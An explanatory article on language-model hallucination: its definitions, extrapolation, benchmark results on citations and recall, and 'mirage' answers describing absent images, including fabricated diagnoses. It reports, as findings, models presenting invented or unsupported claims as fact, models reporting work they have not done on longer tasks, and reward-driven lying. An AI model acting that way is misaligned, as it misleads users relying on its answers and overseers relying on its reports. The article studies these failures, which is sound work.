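# Hallucination and unflagged extrapolation in language models, and why models often cannot report it

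## What counts as hallucination, and when is an extrapolation unwarranted?

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that is presented as fact but is either false or supported by neither the model's input nor its training. Examples include an invented court case and a wrong date of birth. Hallucinations usually have the same assured tone as the model's well-supported statements, so readers often can't identify them by the wording.

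Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as a hallucination, and this affects their measurements. Much of the disagreement is about whether to check a statement against the document the model was given, the text it was trained on, or the world.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives the example of a text that begins "The dog barks at the". Both "cat" and "postman" are likely continuations, and the choice between them is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The basic procedure does not look up facts. It often produces true sentences because they are common in the training text. For example,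 "The capital of France is Paris" appears there far more often than the same sentence with "Berlin" in it.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm tunes the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of language in that text. During post-training, developers refine the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, often by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that reducing hallucinations is often one goal of post-training.

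A trained model has two sources of information, what training left in its parameters and the context. The context is everything the model receives for the task: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents or search results, and the text the model has generated so far. While processing the context, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Users never see these, but researchers with access to the model can record and study them. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. The trace consists of generated tokens like any other output, so it is not a record of the activations and can contain hallucinations.

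A model is calibrated when the probabilities it computes match how often it is right. In an example from *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, if a calibrated weather model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of many days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Calibration in this sense does not cover a model's stated confidence, the certainty it expresses in words, which can differ from the probabilities it computes.

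### Faithfulness and factuality

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the word "hallucination" was first used in computer vision, where it was a positive term for adding plausible detail to an image, for instance to sharpen a blurred one. Researchers on text generation later used the word for a defect. Their programs summarised articles or translated sentences, so there was always a source to compare the output with. The standard definition of a hallucination was therefore content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

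Faithfulness is an output's agreement with the input or source it should be based on, and factuality is its agreement with the world. The two often go together, but a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and an unfaithful summary can add something true that its source does not contain.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that journalists' summaries contained unsupported text about as often as machine summaries did. They took 500 BBC news articles and showed human annotators five one-sentence summaries of each, four by machines and one by the journalist who wrote the article. One article covered a contest for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary correctly put it in 2016, although the article did not support that date. All three annotators marked at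 least one word as unsupported in 73 to 79 per cent of the machine summaries and 76.9 per cent of the journalists' summaries.

Judged on faithfulness alone, the journalists' summaries were no better than the systems'. But over 90 per cent of the best system's hallucinations were factually wrong, whereas the researchers presumed, without checking, that the journalists had mostly added things they knew. The systems in this study are long obsolete, so their percentages are no guide to current error rates, but the study is still a good reason to measure faithfulness and factual accuracy separately.

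### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article described him as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain. Ji and colleagues define the terms more sharply, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the article mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine but not China, a summary's claim that China has started trials is extrinsic, though it may well be true.

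This scheme works well for summaries but less well for chatbots, because users often ask a chatbot questions without supplying a source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how researchers responded. Some replaced the old pair of terms with factuality and faithfulness. Others objected that factuality is a separate problem, because judging it requires an authority outside the model. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *HalluLens*, a hallucination test suite, and define hallucination accordingly. Kalai and colleagues use yet another definition.

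| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material from the source | Adds material that one cannot infer from the source |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input | Inconsistent with the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality |

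The choice has odd consequences. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris games, a user asks it where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. This is false, but it agrees with the training data, so their definition doesn't count it as a hallucination. They also imagine a document that places the 2024 games on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the definition counts the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games did take place in Paris.

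A good argument for this approach is that the two failures need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information will hallucinate less, but it won't be any better informed, and correcting the Tokyo answer would take newer information. The approach is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

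Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations by their truth, as plausible falsehoods. They note that their mathematical results also hold under the rival definition, because they assume error-free training data, which cannot support a false statement. Real training data does contain errors, so a false statement can count as a hallucination under their definition but not under the rival one. Researchers have not settled on a single definition since. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a broad one that covers incorrect, contradictory and fabricated content. Before comparing two published hallucination rates, it is therefore important to check that both count the same thing.

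### Extrapolation, warranted and unwarranted

Many hallucinations are not inventions from nothing. They begin with something true and stretch it, which makes them harder to spot. An unwarranted extrapolation is a claim that goes further than the available evidence justifies, whether or not the claim happens to be true. To decide whether a claim is one, ask:

1. What evidence was available?
2. How far does the claim go beyond it?
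3. Did the wording flag the step, by marking it as a guess, an inference or an assumption?

Flagging an extrapolation matters because it changes the claim. Evidence too weak to support "the drug works in older people" may be enough to support "the drug might work in older people". But if nothing supports a claim, putting "probably" in front of it still overstates the evidence.

Extrapolation can be warranted. A doctor who prescribes a drug to someone who wasn't in its trial goes beyond what the trial observed. A model that never went beyond its evidence would be of little use. Kalai and colleagues describe two models that would make no errors if their training data had none. One always outputs "I don't know", and the other recites random passages from its training text. Even in summarising, where standards of faithfulness are strict, Maynez and colleagues defend additions from background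 knowledge if they are true and improve the summary. They give the example of a good sports report, which reflects an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues are more wary because readers cannot verify such additions from the source, but they note that researchers tolerate more of them in open-ended conversation than in summaries.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize this sentence: "In a trial of 40 adults aged 20 to 35, a drug reduced headaches over four weeks." Here are five sentences the model might generate.

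| Output | Step beyond the input | Flag | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over four weeks, the drug reduced headaches in a trial of 40 adults aged 20 to 35." | None | Not needed | Restatement: warranted |
| "Nobody over 35 took part in the trial." | None, since it follows from the age range | Not needed | Entailed claim: warranted |
| "The drug might also help people over 35, but the trial did not include any." | From the ages in the trial to older people | Yes | Flagged inference: warranted |
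| "The drug reduces headaches." | From 40 young adults over four weeks to people in general, with no time limit | No | Unflagged generalisation: unwarranted |
| "Participants took 50 mg twice a day." | The whole claim, since the input gives no dose | No | Invented detail: unwarranted |

The sentence about nobody over 35 uses words that aren't in the input, but it is still faithful. Maynez and colleagues explicitly exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.

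"The drug reduces headaches" is the most interesting of the five because it looks harmless. It changes only the tense of the input's own words, but that change turns a report on forty people into a claim about the drug's general effect. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction doesn't help much here. The sentence does not contradict the input, so Ji and colleagues would presumably call it extrinsic, but it also misrepresents material from the input, which is how Maynez and colleagues describe an intrinsic hallucination. The invented dose is easier to classify under either scheme, and probably easier for a careful reader to catch, since a quick look at the source shows no dose.

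The classification also depends on which evidence counts. If the drug were ibuprofen, a model's training data would contain ample evidence that the drug relieves headaches, so the general claim would be warranted as a statement about the world. It would still be unfaithful as a summary of this trial, because it would attribute to a four-week study of forty people a finding that rests on much more evidence. Warrant is also a matter of degree. "The drug reduces headaches in young adults" extrapolates less than the general claim, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a trial of forty people is enough to support it.

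The same three questions apply to stranger cases, such as mirages, where a model describes an image it never received, and over-inference, where it attributes traits to a user that the user's statements do not support.

### Error, lying, bullshit and confabulation

Not every mistake by a model is a hallucination. A misspelled word, for example, is an error but not a false claim. Kalai and colleagues accordingly treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. Some cases are hard to classify. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials (there is one). They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, though one could equally call it a counting error. Popular misconceptions are also hard to classify. A model that repeats one has said something false, so the broad definition counts it as a hallucination, but the model has not extrapolated,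 because its training data supported the claim.

A liar asserts something he believes is false to make someone else believe it. Hallucination requires no such intention, and most discussions of it do not assume one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* treats cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward separately, because similar symptoms can have different causes and grouping them is unhelpful.

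Some philosophers think "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination". Harry Frankfurt, in his essay "On Bullshit", distinguished the liar, who misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, from the bullshitter, who is indifferent to whether what he says is true. Three philosophers argued in 2024 that the second description fits ChatGPT. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* presents their argument alongside the passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false. The term therefore describes how a statement is produced, and it could apply to a model even if everything the model output were true.

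Fisher accepts part of this, but she objects that indifference, in the ordinary sense, is a state of mind, and that something without intentions cannot be a speaker. She proposes a definition that works for machines, on which a model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim that it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. On this definition models can bullshit but do not have to, since developers could build in a check. In October 2023 Fisher prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it replied with a detailed story. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of such an incident. Two conversations prove little, and Fisher does not claim to know what caused the change, but they are some evidence against the idea that a model must accept whatever a prompt assumes.

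The more common objection to "hallucination" comes from medicine, where the word means perception without a stimulus, and language models do not perceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising the error, which occurs in dementia and after some brain injuries. The term suits a system that fills gaps with plausible material, and in their view it does not imply consciousness. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) adds that "hallucination" stigmatises people who do hallucinate. The dispute continues in Vannacci's *Borrowing Carefully* (2026), which argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

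"Confabulation" has problems too. Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand it. It also borrows from human psychology, just as "hallucination" does, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes human and machine confabulation as similar in observable behaviour but quite different in mechanism. The word also has a narrower technical sense in work on semantic entropy, where it means an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model that confabulates names the right variant of a protein on some runs and the wrong one on others. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but nearly everyone uses it, and replacing it with a term that already has two meanings would not obviously make things clearer.

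### A lucky guess and a short story

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Suppose a fourth attempt had been right by chance. That answer would be a hallucination if the term means a statement without support, but not if it means a plausible falsehood. Either way, it would certainly be an unwarranted extrapolation, because the model had no better grounds for the fourth date than for the other three.

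Judging a claim by its support seems more useful than judging it by its truth. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right (ignoring leap years), so someone who relies on such guesses will usually be wrong, even if the last one was correct. A test that checks only whether answers are true cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Most tests work this way because a correct answer is much easier to recognise than a well-founded one.

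Defining hallucination as any false or unsupported text would include fiction. If a user asks for a story about a woman who joins the headache trial, nearly every sentence will be false and unsupported. Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended generation, such as storytelling, "requires the model to hallucinate". That is a fair description if hallucination means any text without a basis in the input, but it doesn't match how people ordinarily use the word. Requiring that the statement appear as fact excludes fiction. Fisher reaches a similar result by considering the prompt, arguing that output can be true or false, in the relevant sense, only when the user was looking for facts.

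Fiction must still be faithful to the user's request. If the user asks for a heroine of 28 and she is 50 in the story, the output is unfaithful to its input, even though there is no real-world fact about her age. The exemption from factual accuracy also applies only to the requested fiction. If the user then asks whether the woman in the story really took part in the trial, an answer of "yes" is a hallucination.

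## How often do current models get facts and citations wrong?

Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models range from about 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both extremes. The low rate comes from LongFact, a test in which models write at length about well-documented topics. The high rates come from the paper's own test, in which models answer questions about subjects such as medical guidelines and research papers and must cite a source for their factual claims.

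The newest models invent far fewer references than models from a year ago and, in some cases, are much better at declining to answer when they don't know. There is much less evidence on whether the sources they cite support what they write.

### Three ways to divide the same errors

Published error rates differ partly because they divide by different totals. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its 20 errors are 20 per cent of all the questions, 29 per cent of the 70 it attempted, and 40 per cent of the 50 it did not get right.

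All three rates are reasonable, but they have different uses. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs the 29 per cent, which is the share of answers that are wrong. The 40 per cent is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the last of these in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual recall. The test divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. HalluHard uses two denominators. In law, research and medicine, it divides hallucinated claims by all the claims that could be extracted and checked. A model that declines a question usually makes no claims, so this rate is closest to the 29 per cent. In programming, it divides responses that contain a hallucination by all responses, which is closest to the 20 per cent.

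The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 8 wrong and declines 2, while another gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines 60. The first is wrong on 8 per cent of all questions and the second on 20 per cent. But as a share of the questions each model did not get right, the first model's errors are 80 per cent and the second's are 25 per cent. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high "hallucination rate" on the second measure even though it rarely gives a wrong answer.

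### HalluHard: does the source support the claim?

HalluHard contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. The research questions are based on the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on published clinical guidelines, and the programming questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

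Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-ups, one at a time. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automated judge then breaks the answers in law, research and medicine into single claims and searches the web for the cited sources. It can read full texts, including PDFs, whereas many earlier systems had access only to search-engine snippets. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

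The second check catches errors that are easy to miss. For example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for software packages, functions and settings that do not exist. A response with even one invented function counts as a hallucination.

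To limit costs, the researchers sampled 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three cited domains and up to five claims from each response. These were the percentages for the strongest Claude and GPT models they tested:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
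| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search helped a great deal overall, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in programming. The averages also mix two kinds of rate, because errors are counted per claim in three of the four domains and per response in the fourth.

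The test counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so the 60 per cent is not the share of Claude's statements that were false. A model without web search has to produce its citations from memory. The test measures whether a reader who follows the citation will find support for the claim. That matters a lot in law and medicine, but it is a stricter standard than whether the claim is true.

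The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their consensus on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9 per cent of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 92.5 per cent. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but a fall from 60 to 30 per cent is much too large to dismiss.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

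For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both checks, so the percentages overlap.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed about four-fifths of reference failures for both models, but content failures fell by only 30 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 65 per cent for Claude. With search, nearly all the references were sound, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims in this domain still went beyond what their sources supported.

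One reason is that search can help a model find a paper that it then can't read. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers, which they think probably explains the gap between the two. If so, Claude's lower rate may partly reflect its tendency to cite sources that are easier to read.

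In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. An invented reference stays in the context for later turns. Rates fell in programming, where conversations tended to narrow from "build this" to "fix this function", which left less room for invention.

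More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 28.8 per cent with a little, rose to 33.5 per cent at the medium setting and fell to 25.7 per cent at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 per cent at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

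### Obscure things and invented things

A high rate on HalluHard could mean that models invent freely, or only that precise answers about obscure subjects are difficult. To investigate, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up.

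The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented than when it was real but obscure, in which case they more often guessed wrong. Bang and colleagues had seen something similar, and concluded that models can recognise many things that don't exist.

The suggested explanation is that a made-up title matches nothing in the training data, whereas an obscure paper has left a few traces there, too weak to support a reliable answer but enough to give a guess some chance of being right. Training can then reward guessing. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on tests that use invented items, because a model can pass them and still guess about a little-known paper or a small-town gallery, and most users ask about things that exist.

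### Recall among the newest models

HalluHard's published rates cover models from late 2025 and earlier. AA-Omniscience compares newer models, but it tests recall and does not check citations. Its original version has 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

The main result is a net score from -100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or declines every question. The model in the example above would score 30 (50 minus 20).

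When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, and by November these were the leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 in another setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
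| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The real improvement over the year is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

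Different models lead on the three measures because Claude Fable 5.1 gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable got about 68 per cent of questions right and 22 per cent wrong, while Carbon got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. By the company's definition, the hallucination rate is nearly 70 per cent for Fable and 11 per cent for Carbon.

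Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, but Carbon is clearly the better choice for someone who can't. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, the lowest of all the models. However, it is not in the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

### A developer's own figures

Developers also publish hallucination rates for their own models, which are harder for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, compared with 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figures changed on launch day, 3 September. Archived copies of the announcement show 4.2 per cent for Astra in the early afternoon and 2 per cent by 5:20 p.m. Sol's rate fell to 9.4 per cent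 in the same revision. By the following evening, both were back to their original values.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. That is plausible, but a few points are enough to halve the 4 per cent rate. Astra did better than Sol in both versions of the figures, so the improvement is more believable than either exact number.

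Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions. Without such details, Astra's 4.2 per cent cannot be meaningfully compared with Gemini 4 Argon's 4 per cent, which comes from a different test, AA-Omniscience.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

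Invented references are probably the best-known kind of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, although some other models still did. In a commentary with the same title, Turner (2026) describes the best current models' fabrication rate as at or close to zero.

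The test was part of a larger Stanford project in which Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called the finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the finding that models fabricate citations. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

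A finding like this one could be labelled "expired" while about one citation in ten was still fake, since a fifth of 55 per cent is 11 per cent. The label also describes the trend across models, and an individual model can be much worse. The work appeared as a web page, and UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a *Nature* report, notes that it was not peer reviewed.

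In HalluHard, more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had a faulty reference when the model worked without search. The Stanford result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it concerns newer models and a different task. A model writing a literature review is fairly free to choose which works to cite, and it can choose famous ones. HalluHard's questions often concern little-known papers, and its follow-up questions require more detail.

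More importantly, the studies count different things. The Stanford comparison counts citations to works that do not exist. HalluHard also counts claims that the cited work does not support, and these were the more common failure in every domain with citations. For GPT-5.2 with web search, only 6.4 per cent of research claims had faulty references, but 51.6 per cent were not supported by the cited work. The newest models may therefore have almost stopped inventing papers while still misreporting real ones. Queen and Zou's own results also suggest this, since the findings that models hallucinate in niche subjects and invent software packages have weakened but still hold.

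### Invented references in published papers

Although language models have improved, researchers at Columbia University and other institutions found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). They consider language models a likely cause. They are worried that many of the fake references are in review articles, which shape clinical guidelines.

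This is compatible with the Stanford result. UA.News reports that Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia, attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones. If models invented references a tenth as often but researchers used them twenty times as much, the number of fake references would still double. Papers also take months to appear, so some published this year contain text from models since replaced.

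Counts like this depend on how many people use the models, how many check the output before submitting it, and how hard anyone looks for errors afterwards, so they don't measure a model's error rate. A reference that doesn't exist is fairly easy to find by searching databases, but the search won't catch a real reference attached to a claim it doesn't support. Similarly, a judge can catch an invented case in a court filing by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

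## What do models do when the input lacks what the task needs?

If a user asks about an X-ray but the upload fails, a model should reply that there is no X-ray. In tests of leading models from late 2025, the models usually described one anyway. With text, models sometimes turn the results of a small study into general facts or replace a document's claims with more familiar ones, and in longer tasks they sometimes report work they have not done. A missing image is the clearest case, because every visual detail in the answer must come from somewhere other than the input.

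### Descriptions of images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing uncertainty or saying that it assumes an image. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, which it defines as adding unsupported details to a genuine task, because in a mirage the model invents the input itself. If hallucination means any unsupported statement presented as fact, a mirage is one kind of hallucination. A mirage can still lead to a correct answer.

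The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include X-rays, bird photographs, newspapers and circuit diagrams. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent only the text. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and a response that did neither counted as a mirage.

Every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60 per cent. The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified it.

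Evaluators often instruct models to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, the instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90 and 100 per cent, probably because it implies that there is visual evidence to use.

The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than the same models did through their APIs. This advantage disappeared when the researchers added a line saying that the message had one attachment. All of these models now have successors, so current rates may differ. But within the study, newer versions did not reliably do better, and some had higher rates than the versions they replaced.

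### Diagnoses from missing scans

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but in total it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

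This test was demanding because the prompt stated there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". It was also realistic, because software that passes images to a model may add that kind of label automatically, and the image can still get lost on the way. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, verifying whether the image arrived is difficult in such applications.

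The skew towards disease was observed in only one model, and errors in the other direction may be just as dangerous. In one Phantom-0 example, GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report on a missing chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality. For a patient with pneumonia, that report would be worse than a false alarm.

### Right answers without the image

Models can often answer questions about images correctly without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were missing. For example, on 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5 per cent correctly with the images and 44 per cent without them, so it kept about 71 per cent of its score.

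That percentage is not corrected for guessing. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology, and random guessing would get about half of those right. A model that scored 75 per cent with the images would therefore keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing. The prompts for the multiple-choice tests also told the model that it must select an answer, so they did not allow it to decline. The result is therefore better evidence of how predictable the questions are than of how readily models invent images.

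The paper also claims that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. Its own results for Gemini 3 Pro on the microscopy questions do not fit this claim. The model got 32 per cent right without images and 68.8 per cent with them, so the images added about 37 percentage points, slightly more than the model scored without them.

There is better evidence that the questions are predictable. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It could only have done this by learning patterns in how people write such questions and answers.

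They then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without an image. This eliminated about three-quarters of the questions on three of the tests. Luck explains some of that too. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right about half the time.

### What happens when a model is told to guess

One experiment gave GPT-5.1 questions about images without the images. In one version, the prompt didn't mention that anything was missing. In the other, the model was told that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, with a reason. It was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. On the test that covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

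Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two ways of answering a question about a missing image. When told to guess, a model relies cautiously on obvious clues in the question. When it proceeds as if the image were there, it also draws on subtler patterns.

The experiment does show that the wording of a prompt can change how well a model uses the same information. People who design visual tests often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, so they will miss some of those questions.

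The comparison does not show that there is a separate mode of answering, because the prompts differed in several ways. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and it contradicted an earlier instruction to answer from the provided image. Either change could have lowered accuracy. The comparison also involved only one model. A better experiment would change one part of the prompt at a time, in several models, and also check whether the activations differ. The researchers describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

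### Filling in the likeliest image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train models on images. Each training example has an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. The training algorithm gives the model a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave A a lower probability.

Even a perfect model has some loss if the question and image together leave the answer uncertain. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has only the question. The difference between them is the price of ignoring the image:

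I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

Ignoring the image raises a model's lowest achievable loss by the amount of information the image adds beyond the question. Suppose the image always settles the answer. If half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", the increase is 1 bit per question. It falls to 0.47 bits if 90 per cent are "yes", and to 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Training therefore penalises a model only slightly for ignoring images when the answers are predictable from the questions.

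Every question in the training data comes with a suitable image, so the loss does not depend on what the model would output without one. No example trains the model to say that an image is missing, so its response when one is missing is a side effect of what it learned from other examples.

Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

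p(a|q,∅) = ∫ p(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv

The left side is the probability of answer a to question q when there is no image. On the right, p(a|q,v) is the probability of that answer given image v, and p̂(v|q) is how likely that image is to accompany the question. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model will answer roughly as if it had received an image of that kind. Statisticians call this way of filling in a missing value "imputation".

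This would explain the alarming diagnoses. People tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something noteworthy, so the image most likely to accompany a question about a mole may well show a melanoma.

In this account, the penalty for ignoring the image is proved, but the averaging is an assumption. The proof also doesn't show that real models ignore images. They clearly use them, since images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points in the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

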